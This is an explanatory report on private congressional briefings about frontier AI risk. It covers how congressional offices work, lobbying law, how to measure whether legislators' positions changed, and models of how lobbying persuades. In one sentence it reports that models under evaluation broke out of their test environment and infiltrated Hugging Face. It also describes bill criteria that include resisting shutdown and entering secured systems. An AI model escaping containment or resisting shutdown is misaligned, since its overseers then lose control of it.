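# Congressional briefings on frontier AI risk: whether meetings with legislators and their staff change public positions

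## How a congressional office works and what an AI-risk briefing is

Congressional briefings on frontier AI risk are private meetings in which outsiders, or sometimes Congress's own staff, explain to members of the United States Congress and their aides how frontier AI might cause serious harm. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The practice is recent. In spring 2023 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, asked ten to twenty people in AI governance about talking to congressional aides and found that most of them had never done it. The researcher then held some 50 to 70 meetings in Washington in two months, and organised campaigns followed. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, which the researcher wrote under the pseudonym Orpheus, is one of the few first-hand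 accounts of such work and describes who came to the meetings, what they asked and what they wanted to take away.

The people who arrange these meetings hope the legislator will then take a public position by voting, giving a speech, asking a question at a hearing, or cosponsoring another member's bill, which means formally signing on in support. Visitors usually meet an aide rather than the legislator, so any influence on the legislator's position usually has to pass through staff.

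### The member's office

Each of the 535 voting members of Congress hires a personal staff and runs it largely as they like, so job titles are only a rough guide to what staffers do, and job advertisements are a better one. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, sorted 1,377 advertisements that personal offices had placed over about ten years and identified the usual duties of each post.

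The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and manages the office. Meetings at that level usually depend on an existing personal relationship, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Congressional Staff Guide*, written for doctors who lobby. The legislative director ranks next and leads the policy team. In the House the director briefs the member on all policy matters, and in the Senate the director oversees the recommendations on how to vote. Legislative assistants rank below the director and do most of the work relevant to a briefing. They draft bills and amendments, write memos and floor statements, and meet advocacy groups. Legislative correspondents, who are generally entry-level, answer constituents' mail and track bills, but they take meetings too. Interns and fellows come last. A fellow is a temporary aide, sometimes a scientist or engineer, whose salary an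 outside programme often pays.

Of the 43 job titles the Congressional Research Service analysed, only military legislative assistant is tied to a policy subject. Technology normally falls to a legislative assistant who may cover as many as nine issues at once, and job advertisements for the role ask for no more than two years of relevant experience in Congress. Petersen (2010), writing for the same agency in *Congressional Staff*, similarly noted that career ladders in Congress are short and that aides can take on large responsibilities quickly. An aide who is hearing about the risks of advanced AI for the first time may therefore already be the office's authority on the subject. Orpheus met mostly legislative assistants and correspondents, with a few legislative directors, but observed that even an intern or fellow can have real influence if the member trusts them as the expert.

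If the briefing persuades the aide, the next step is a memo to senior staff. The legislative director weighs the pros and cons of the issue and the chief of staff judges the politics, according to the Gerontological Society of America's guide for its own members. Then the legislator decides. If the legislator supports a bill, the aide asks the sponsor's office to add the legislator's name, and the cosponsorship enters the public record. For a public statement, the communications director turns the aide's talking points into a press release, speech or post. Experienced legislative assistants also draft the questions that legislators read out at hearings. The idea therefore has to get past several people, and the person who finally speaks about it in public may never have met the visitor.

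Committee staff are a separate group who work for a committee, under its chair or the senior member of the minority party. They cover fewer subjects in more depth and prepare the text on which the committee votes. Chairs have powers that ordinary members lack. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists control of hearing agendas, document requests, subpoenas and staff reports among them. Finding the right committee for AI is hard because the subject touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. The committees responsible also rarely move together, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (September 2026). The chairs will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees after winning both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections.

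### What a briefing is, and its usual forms

In this report, a briefing is a private meeting, one-on-one or in a small group, in which outsiders or staff explain an issue to a legislator or the legislator's aides. A hearing covers some of the same material in public. The chair sets the subject, witnesses testify on the record, and the members' questions are themselves public positions. In a mass-message campaign, constituents send an office the same email or make the same call. These messages go to the legislative correspondent and mainly show how many voters care about the issue. A campaign donation helps fund re-election and need not come with any explanation of an issue. Federal law forbids soliciting donations in a congressional office, and charities may not make them.

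Most briefings are short office meetings, normally 15 to 30 minutes long, held in one of the buildings around the Capitol or by video call. Orpheus got them by sending a short email to aides who handled technology policy. Orpheus would begin by offering to answer questions, and the aide would usually ask Orpheus to go first. After talking for a few minutes about the Center for AI Safety, security risks from advanced AI and some ideas for regulation, Orpheus would stop and wait. Some aides then asked about human extinction. Others asked what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many needed the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones, so a large part of such a meeting was a tutorial. Orpheus thought the meetings went well but cautioned that aides are supposed to be kind to visitors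 and will not tell them that they wasted the office's time. That caution applies to every account of this kind.

In a live demonstration, the visitors run an AI system in front of the aides, who can then judge behaviour they have seen. This works for things current systems do, such as finding a flaw in software, but not for systems that do not exist yet.

The closed group session brings several members or aides together. A caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest, is a natural host. House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it already had more than two dozen members and planned to help inform Congress's response when AI systems malfunction. Some group sessions are classified. In September 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in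 the Senate, demanded a classified session for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Members may not repeat the secrets they hear in a classified session, so outsiders will have trouble tracing a senator's later change of position to anything said there.

### The risks presented and the policies requested

Briefers discuss some mix of misuse, loss of control and superintelligence. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, such as by breaking into a power company's network or developing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the worry is that people could permanently lose control of such a system, which might end in human extinction. Many who worry about this expect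 superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

A briefer has much more evidence for some of these risks than for others. Misuse is a familiar kind of problem, and loss of control now has small-scale examples. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. That episode contributed to the alarm of September 2026. Superintelligence remains a forecast, and the case for taking it seriously rests on argument and on trends in what AI can do.

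Perhaps for that reason, early briefers led with less exotic risks. Orpheus included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and rarely made either the main point, but later regretted not stressing them more. Aides had turned out less sceptical than expected. Several said they could well imagine AI causing security disasters, but made clear that they had no plans to work on the issue. Briefings therefore vary in subject, and an office that was worried about AI in 2023 was not necessarily worried about superintelligence.

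The policies vary even more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from after the midterms, describes proposals that run from light to drastic:

- The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would make it easier for people to report flaws in AI systems voluntarily.
- The FRONTIER Act would oblige developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
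- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard the public.

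The last bill defines superintelligence by criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. These are much more concrete than the usual definition, and an aide who has heard only the usual one could misjudge what the bill covers. A legislator can support incident reporting and oppose a ban without inconsistency, so "supports action on AI risk" is too loose a description of anybody's position.

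As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted binding safety duties for frontier AI developers. Federal proposals for audits, incident reporting and shutdown powers had yet to become law in late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Congress has passed narrower measures, including a section of the December 2025 defence act that set up a Pentagon committee to plan for advanced AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* lists the committee's report as due to Congress by 31 January 2027. Three bills to restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment had been cleared for the next defence act but had not passed as of 4 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Democratic majorities that arrive in January will still face a presidential veto and, for most bills, a 60-vote threshold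 in the Senate.

### Who does the briefing

Advocacy groups press for particular policies. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation takes credit for helping a section on assessing AI models survive the final negotiations over the 2025 defence act. This is the group's own claim, and the section's survival alone doesn't prove who saved it. Research institutes bring studies and technical knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety did through Orpheus, although the meetings were Orpheus's idea and the Center only approved them.

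Companies have more at stake commercially. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, visited Capitol Hill at the end of 2025, when his company was fighting a bill to give American buyers priority in buying its chips. Individual scientists also advise Congress, some while working there. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, served as an AI policy adviser in the Senate and drew on that work in *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* (2025). Unlike a visitor, an adviser like her can brief the same people every week.

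### When a briefing is lobbying

American law answers this twice, once for public disclosure and once for tax, and the answers do not match.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a communication with a member or an aide is a lobbying contact if someone makes it on behalf of a client or employer and it concerns the content or adoption of legislation, or federal policy more generally, even if there is no bill. Testimony at a hearing and written answers to an office's request for specific information are exempt. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they are paid for the work, make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client or employer on lobbying over three months. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying costs exceed a threshold, which has been $16,000 a quarter since January 2025.

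Tax law matters most to charities, which can offer donors a tax deduction. They may lobby, but only as a limited part of their work. Most can choose a test based on spending, which allows them to spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual charitable spending and smaller shares of the rest, with a cap of $1 million a year. Under this test, a meeting with an aide is lobbying if the visitor refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Explaining how an AI system might escape human control is education, but asking the aide to have the member cosponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is lobbying, as is pressing for a specific legislative proposal that nobody has yet introduced. A balanced analysis of a bill can count as education even if it reaches a conclusion, provided it does not urge the reader to act. Groups organised under section 501(c)(4)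 of the tax code, whose donors get no deduction, may lobby without such a ceiling, so some advocates run one organisation of each type.

An aide's request can lead a charity from education into lobbying. Many of the aides Orpheus met asked for draft legislation, and a charity that supplies a draft and argues for it is lobbying, even if the rest of the meeting was educational. Lobbying disclosures are of little help in reconstructing these meetings. Registered organisations report every quarter on the issues they raised and whether they contacted the House or the Senate, but they do not have to name the offices they visited.

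## What counts as a changed public position, and compared with what

An outsider can rarely find out which offices a campaign visited, so the evidence that a briefing worked has to come from the legislator's later public actions. Before the first meeting, the campaign should write down the outcome it wants, including the action, the policy, the direction and the deadline, as in "The member will cosponsor the FRONTIER Act by the end of June." An outcome like "The member will engage with AI risk" is too vague, because almost anything the office does next would satisfy it.

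A campaign that chooses its measure after the briefings can pick whichever one happened to go up. Suppose it tracks eight measures, the briefings do nothing, and each measure still has a one-in-ten chance of rising noticeably by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. Real measures overlap, so the figure would differ, but a campaign with enough measures will usually find something to report. The deadline also matters, because bills and their cosponsor lists lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. A campaign that starts in December 2026 has to aim at bills that members reintroduce in the new year.

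### A ladder of outcomes

The responses a briefing might produce run roughly from weak to strong:

| Response | What it costs the legislator | How often outsiders can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reception | Half an hour of an aide's time | Never, except through the visitors' own account |
| Follow-up question to the visitors | A little more staff time | Only if the visitors disclose it |
| Public mention of the risk | Little, unless it annoys donors, party leaders or voters | Fairly often, but speeches, posts and interviews are scattered and easy to miss |
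| Hearing question | Part of the roughly five minutes each member gets | Only when a relevant committee holds a hearing, and mostly for its own members |
| Signature on a letter or statement | The member's name beside a specific request | Whenever somebody circulates a letter, and usually only for those who sign |
| Cosponsorship | A dated, searchable endorsement of a bill's text | At any time once a bill exists, for every member of that chamber |
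| Authored bill | Weeks of staff work, and ownership of the criticism | Rarely, because few members write bills on any one subject |
| Recorded vote | A choice that opponents can use at the next election | Almost never on frontier AI |

The order is approximate, since voting with one's party for a popular measure can be less politically risky than signing a controversial letter. For most campaigns, cosponsorship is the best compromise because it is public, dated and tied to a text, and any member of the chamber can do it. Its weakness is that a missing signature does not show opposition, as the office may never have looked at the bill.

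A promise to act ranks below the act itself. In June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require human-level AI to be aligned with human values. That was a public statement of a position, and would count as an authored bill only once he introduced it. Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act when he made the remarks in Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pursue International Agreements*.

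### Awareness, priority and position

Reports of briefing work often don't distinguish between awareness, priority and position. A legislator is aware of a risk if they know about it and think it could be real. Priority is how much time and political capital they give it compared with the office's other work. Their position is the policy they support or oppose.

Awareness can rise a lot without the other two. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes plenty of fear but does not mention any bill that the worried members supported. Some of the aides Orpheus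 met in 2023 were in a similar state.

A legislator can also take superintelligence seriously and want to build it faster. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the June 2025 hearing that the first country to reach artificial superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and that the United States should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He would score near the top on awareness and priority, but his position was far from that of anyone who wants to ban the technology. A campaign that counts "members who now talk about superintelligence" would count him as a success whatever policy it was asking for. Some advocacy organisations use champion scorecards, which rate how much a legislator does for a cause, but these avoid the same mistake only if they also record whether the legislator's efforts support or oppose the policy the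 campaign wants.

### Why thanks, self-reports and staff surveys mislead

Orpheus warned that aides are courteous to visitors, and this politeness bias makes nearly every meeting look like a good one. Members of Congress are also polite in public. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Neal Dunn thanked the whole panel and hoped they would "keep talking to us". He cannot have agreed with both the witness who wanted talks with China about superintelligence and the one who feared that the country would hamper itself by worrying about risks.

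Legislators can thank people for a proposal they do not support, and in a private meeting the visitors may hear only the thanks. In June 2026 the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House members, responded to a draft AI bill from two colleagues. In its statement, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, the commission first expressed appreciation for their bipartisan effort, then said it did not support the draft.

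Aides can't reliably say whether a briefing changed anything. They may want to be kind to the visitors, and may not know what the legislator privately thinks. Even a candid aide can only guess what the office would have done without the meeting. The visitors' impressions are no more reliable, because the visitors have usually spent money on the campaign and may have to justify that spending to a funder.

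In surveys, staffers at least answer without the visitor present. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, has repeatedly asked staff what would influence a legislator who has not yet reached a firm decision. Staff put in-person visits from constituents at or near the top, well above identical mass emails. This helps in choosing between a visit and an email campaign, but it is poor evidence that AI-risk briefings work. The question is about constituents, whereas many briefers are Washington researchers with no tie to the district. It is also about undecided legislators in general, and staff answer from memory and belief, with no check against later votes or cosponsorships. Aides also have an obvious reason to say that their boss listens to voters.

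### Why votes are a poor measure here

A recorded vote is the hardest outcome to dismiss, but Congress rarely holds one on frontier AI. When the Senate voted on state AI laws in July 2025, Congress had not yet taken up a comprehensive AI bill beyond rules on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A year later, in an attack on Republicans, Representative Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat, said he could not name one law with AI guardrails that the House Republican leadership had passed that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

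In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from President Trump's budget bill, a margin that makes the vote a tempting example of changed positions. Senator Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium, and large technology companies and two White House technology advisers wanted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a weaker version with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. She then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision, as Axios (2025) reported. Cruz voted with the majority, since the one dissenter was Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

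Tillis was the only senator who did not vote to strike, so there is almost no difference between senators' votes for briefings to explain. Suppose a campaign had briefed exactly 50 of the 100 senators. Then 98 per cent of the group that included Tillis and 100 per cent of the other group would have voted to strike. The gap would be two percentage points whether or not he was briefed, and however well or badly the briefings had gone.

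Senators had differed more visibly a few days earlier. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reported that Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had asked the Republican leader to remove the moratorium. Three other Republicans had expressed dissatisfaction, and two had said they were uncertain. A researcher who coded those statements as they were made would have recorded differences among senators, none of which appear in the final count.

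The vote was also not about frontier AI risk, and a senator could vote to strike the moratorium without having heard of loss of control. Some Republicans objected to the moratorium because their states had AI laws they valued, or because it put internet grants at risk. Senator Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

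Large bills that cover many subjects create a similar difficulty. Much of Congress's AI legislation is included in the annual defence act. In July 2026, Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii voted against the House version, complaining that Republicans had hijacked the bill, so nobody could infer her view of any AI provision from that vote.

### Compared with what

Suppose a campaign briefs 60 offices and 15 of them later cosponsor its bill. The support rate, meaning the share of briefed legislators who then publicly back the campaign, is 25 per cent. This rate does not measure the briefings' influence, because some of the 15 would have signed anyway. The baseline is how often legislators take the position without a briefing. To estimate it, the campaign needs a comparison group of similar legislators who were not briefed.

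Offices that turned the meeting down are a bad comparison group, because an office that accepts a meeting on AI risk is probably more interested in the subject already. This distortion, called selection, makes briefings look more effective than they are. Random assignment removes it by using a lottery to decide which offices the campaign invites. With enough offices, the invited and uninvited offices will be alike on average in party, seniority and prior interest, and in traits nobody measured.

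In a hypothetical example, a campaign lists 200 House offices that have not cosponsored its bill, picks 100 at random, and invites only those to a briefing. Six months later, it counts the new cosponsors.

| Offices | Number | New cosponsors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, took the meeting | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Invited, did not take it | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| All invited | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Not invited | 100 | 10 | 10% |

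If the campaign compares the offices it met with those that declined, it will find a gap of 17.5 percentage points and will probably announce it. The fair comparison is between all the offices it invited and all those it did not, which is 18 per cent against 10. This 8-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a briefing whether or not the meeting took place. The 40 invited offices that never met anyone should be counted because the lottery made the two groups of 100 alike, and dropping uninterested offices from only one group would reintroduce selection bias.

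The intention-to-treat effect understates the effect of a meeting on an office that accepts one, because it averages in the offices that did not. If the invitation itself changed nobody's mind, all 8 extra cosponsors came from the 60 meetings, and the effect per meeting was 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 percentage points, roughly half the support rate.

Even this result could be due to chance. With 100 offices in each group and cosponsorship this uncommon, a gap of at least 8 points in either direction would arise about one time in ten if briefings had no effect. The House has only 435 voting members, so a campaign cannot reduce the role of chance much by adding offices. Campaigns already under way can sometimes still get a usable comparison by briefing the remaining offices in random order.

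### Coding two hearing questions from June 2025

Krishnamoorthi, Torres and Dunn spoke at the 25 June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Transformer wrote that the members showed an understanding of AI that would have been unthinkable months before, and quoted Tokuda and Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, among others. The official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), allows a closer reading.

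Tokuda spent most of her time on cuts to two federal agencies and on whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use. Then she told Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that artificial superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and asked for written answers.

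This hearing question is good evidence that she was aware of loss of control as a risk, but weak evidence of her position, because she called for strong oversight without backing a particular policy. The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was grateful for the statement but found it strange that she asked two other questions first. The order slightly suggests that the issue was a lower priority for her, although members also save striking questions for the end.

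A coder could easily overstate her position. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes her sentence about existential threats without the opening words that credit the claim to Beall's testimony. A coder working from that version would record the claim as her own assertion. She evidently took the claim seriously, but the full sentence is weaker.

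Johnson's case is more instructive. He said that what the members heard had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them, and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Transformer ended the quotation there, but in the transcript he goes on to say "We have got to win" and asks whether it is risky to put data centres abroad. His next question picked up Clark's statement in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) that winning the race is not enough and "we have to get safety right". Johnson called safety and speed conflicting values and asked how far safety might hurt America's chances. Clark answered that there was no trade-off so far. Johnson said he wanted to believe him, then raised the same worry with Mahnken, who agreed with it "absolutely".

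Johnson therefore also belongs on the hearing-question rung, with high awareness, though it is unclear of what. His questions leaned towards speed, but he added that the country clearly needed to get safety right. A campaign to slow frontier AI down could count him as a doubtful convert at best, and a coder who read only the newsletter's excerpt would probably have misclassified him.

Searches turn up no statement on AI risk by Tokuda from before the hearing. That is weak evidence that she had made none, since remarks at local events can rarely be found by searching. Johnson had sat on the China committee since January 2023, a seat he attributed partly to his work on farm security, according to Aberdeen Insider's *Dusty Johnson mixes policy, politics in efforts to counter China*. At an AI forum in August 2023, he warned that China was ahead in 27 of 31 emerging technologies. Coverage by South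 Dakota's public broadcaster, SDPB (2023), included no remarks from him about losing control of AI.

Their later records are consistent with this reading. Three months after the hearing, Johnson (2025) wrote in the weekly column *New and Improved* that "America must win this race". His position looks the same before, during and after the hearing. There is less evidence for Tokuda. Office of Rep. Jill Tokuda's *Press Releases* (2026) lists 20 releases between June and mid-November 2026, one of which concerns AI. It announces a letter she led, urging the president not to make concessions to China on advanced chips. Signing a letter is one rung above asking a question at a hearing, but this letter concerns a different policy. None of the 20 releases mentions superintelligence.

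The cause of the questions is harder to establish. The committee had named its witnesses a week earlier, in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), so staff had time to prepare. Beall (2025) wrote of "existential risk with ASI" in his submitted testimony but said "catastrophic" and "crisis" in the matching passages of his spoken statement. Tokuda's "existential" is closer to the written version, which suggests that she or an aide had read it. Johnson cited Beall's remark about being numb to headlines, but Beall was talking about headlines on the race with China, and Johnson made them headlines about the dangers of AI. The public testimony is enough to explain the language in both cases.

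None of this rules out a private briefing. The only sign of earlier contact in the transcript involves Dunn, who greeted Clark with "good to see you again" and cited his newsletter. Advocates had also been active in Johnson's state. A year before the hearing, *South Dakotans Have a Unique Opportunity to Call for Safe AI Legislation* (Green-Lowe, 2024) urged readers of a local paper to press Congress, but nothing connects that article to Johnson's questions.

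To claim credit for Tokuda's question, a campaign would need a dated record of a meeting with her office before the hearing, and some sign that the question drew on the meeting rather than on Beall. Her last point is the most promising place to look for that sign. Beall's written testimony does not discuss an AI system that escapes every government's control and becomes an actor in its own right, so the idea may have come from somewhere else. The source could equally have been a briefing or an aide's own reading, and comparing her with similar committee members who had no briefing would not settle which.

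## Why a briefing might change a legislator's position, or fail to

A legislator who cosponsors a bill after a briefing may have changed their mind. Or they may have agreed all along but had no aide with time to read the bill, or they may have followed a trusted colleague who signed the week before. The public record looks the same in all three cases. A campaign that wants to repeat the result needs to know which happened, because converting sceptics, helping allies and recruiting influential members require different meetings with different offices. Researchers have theories about each, but they developed them to explain lobbying in general rather than briefings on AI.

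### Advice from someone who wants something

The most natural account is that a legislator who is unsure what a policy would do changes their view after an expert explains it. But the expert usually wants a particular result. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice that has no direct consequences for the adviser and that the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such advice when the adviser's goals differ from the listener's.

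Suppose the danger from a new AI system, θ, lies between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), and the legislator considers every value equally likely. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The adviser knows the true danger but wants rules stricter than that by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. If *a* is the strictness of the rules, then under the standard formulas in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the legislator's payoff is −(θ − *a*)² and the adviser's is −(θ + *b* − *a*)². Each loses more the further the rules are from what they want.

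The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If the legislator took reports at face value, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who knew that the danger was 0.4 would report 0.5. A legislator who expected this would discount the report, and the adviser would then exaggerate further. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can credibly report only a range that contains the danger. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative messages possible are "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for a danger above it. The legislator responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so an adviser who knows that the danger is above or below 0.3 gains nothing by sending the wrong message.

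With a bias of 0.2, the line falls to 0.1, so "high" covers nine-tenths of the possibilities. Hearing "high" moves the legislator only from 0.5, the position they would choose without advice, to 0.55. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the legislator learns nothing.

The political scientists Gilligan and Krehbiel applied this reasoning to Congress, with committee members as the advisers and the full chamber as the listener. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) tested their theory in an experiment where two biased committee members advised a legislature. Their advice still improved its decisions, but less information got through when their biases were more extreme. An adviser with an agenda can therefore be useful, as long as the agenda is not too far from the listener's own.

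A legislator can discount a warning without knowing any of this theory. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a risk is serious, or 20 cases in 100. A neutral expert would warn about it in 18 of those 20 cases, and by mistake in 8 of the other 80. A warning from this expert raises the chance to 18 out of 26, or 69 per cent. A committed campaigner would warn in all 20 serious cases but also in 72 of the other 80, so the same warning from the campaigner raises the chance only to 20 out of 92, or 22 per cent.

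A campaigner's warning, even if sincere and correct, is unlikely to persuade a legislator who thinks the campaigner would give it even if it were false. Campaigners are therefore most persuasive when they say something unexpected, such as that a popular AI bill is unnecessary. An executive who warns about their own company's product can also be persuasive, unless the legislator's aide suspects that the company wants rules its competitors would find harder to meet.

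In *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, Hirsch, Kang and colleagues (2023) argue that politicians are shorter of time than of expertise, so a professional lobbyist is useful mainly as a filter who brings only requests worth granting. In their account, a lobbyist who brings every request loses the politician's trust. They tested this with the reports that lobbyists for foreign interests must file, which, unlike most lobbying reports, name the politicians contacted. Lobbyists were more likely to have contact with politicians who shared their ideology, but brought each of those politicians fewer clients. That fits the filter argument, although it is a correlation and covers only foreign clients.

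*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places advice on a continuum between cheap talk and verifiable information, which an adviser can withhold but not falsify. A live demonstration or a company's incident report is near the verifiable end, though visitors can still choose to show the one run in which a model misbehaved. A forecast about superintelligence is near the cheap-talk end, because an aide cannot check it before acting. If this account is right, the same visitor should find it easier to change an office's position on misuse than on superintelligence.

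### Help for legislators who already agree

Studies since the 1960s have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, not with the undecided, as they would if lobbying were mainly persuasion. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as donated labour. Legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on. In this account, a lobbyist who specialises in one issue doesn't change a legislator's preferences, but helps one who already shares the goal do more about it by supplying analysis, draft text, speeches and news of what other offices are planning.

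Even a friendly office will spend some of the time a briefer saves it on other issues. Suppose an office gives AI 10 per cent of its working time, and a briefer writes a speech that saves it ten hours. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, it will spend one of those hours on AI and nine on other issues. An office that gives AI 60 per cent of its time would spend six of the ten hours on AI. This is why Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies.

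Help that requires the office to contribute something avoids part of the problem. Hall and Deardorff compare it to a matching grant, which recipients get only if they add money of their own. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the legislator likes it, and an aide drops other work to develop it with the lobbyist. The office now does more on the lobbyist's issue and may do less on other issues.

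The theory predicts that briefings will make allies more active but change almost no legislator's position. It also predicts that legislators will meet groups that have neither campaign money nor a large membership, since such groups can still do useful work for them. This matters for AI-risk charities, which are not allowed to make campaign donations. The aides who asked Orpheus for draft legislation in 2023 wanted this kind of help.

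Hearings should show the effect clearly. Hall and Miler (2008) applied the theory to legislators' oversight of government agencies, which takes a lot of work for little reward, and argued that interest groups subsidise this work too. A set of prepared hearing questions is a small subsidy of this kind, and a member who uses them can take a new public position without having changed their mind.

The information and subsidy accounts differ most over offices with no settled view. An uncommitted legislator has the most to learn, but Hall and Deardorff expect help given to such an office to be wasted. They think persuasion is possible but that the conditions for it are uncommon. One reason they give is that legislators already get information from committee reports, party whips, colleagues and the White House, so another source adds little. This argument is weaker for a new technical subject that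 those sources have barely covered, such as frontier AI in 2023, but it has become stronger as AI has moved into the news.

### Getting onto the agenda

A briefing may matter simply because it brings AI to the attention of an office that would otherwise have worked on other issues, even if the aide learns nothing surprising and the visitors do none of the office's work.

The best evidence for this account comes from state legislatures. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records of the positions that organisations took on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. It found no sign that lobbying won votes on the committees responsible for the bills, but lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Lobbying against a bill predicted its fate better than lobbying for it. Groups may choose to work on bills that are already advancing, so the study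 does not prove that lobbying helped them advance. If it did, a campaign would gain more from the attention of a committee chair, who controls an agenda, than from that of an ordinary member.

A briefing can make a legislator pay more attention to AI without making them support the campaign's policy. Representative Torres was paying close attention to superintelligence when he called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project. If a briefing changes only attention, the office should mention AI more often soon afterwards, whether for or against the campaign's policy, and then gradually return to mentioning it as often as before.

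### Cues from colleagues

A legislator who has no time to study a bill can copy the position of a trusted colleague who has studied it. This practice, called cue-taking, would let a campaign reach many offices by convincing one. It could also get around the cheap-talk problem, because a member who distrusts an advocacy group may trust a fellow member of the same party and committee, whose goals are closer to their own.

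Lobbyists also have a reason to meet with legislators who already agree with them. *Seeking friends and influencers* (Alemán and Dockendorff, 2024) describes two formal models of why. In Schnakenberg's model, groups inform allies because allies can pass the information to colleagues who would not believe it from the group. Awad's model adds that a moderate ally is a better messenger than an extreme one, because the moderate's views are closer to those of the legislators the group wants to convince.

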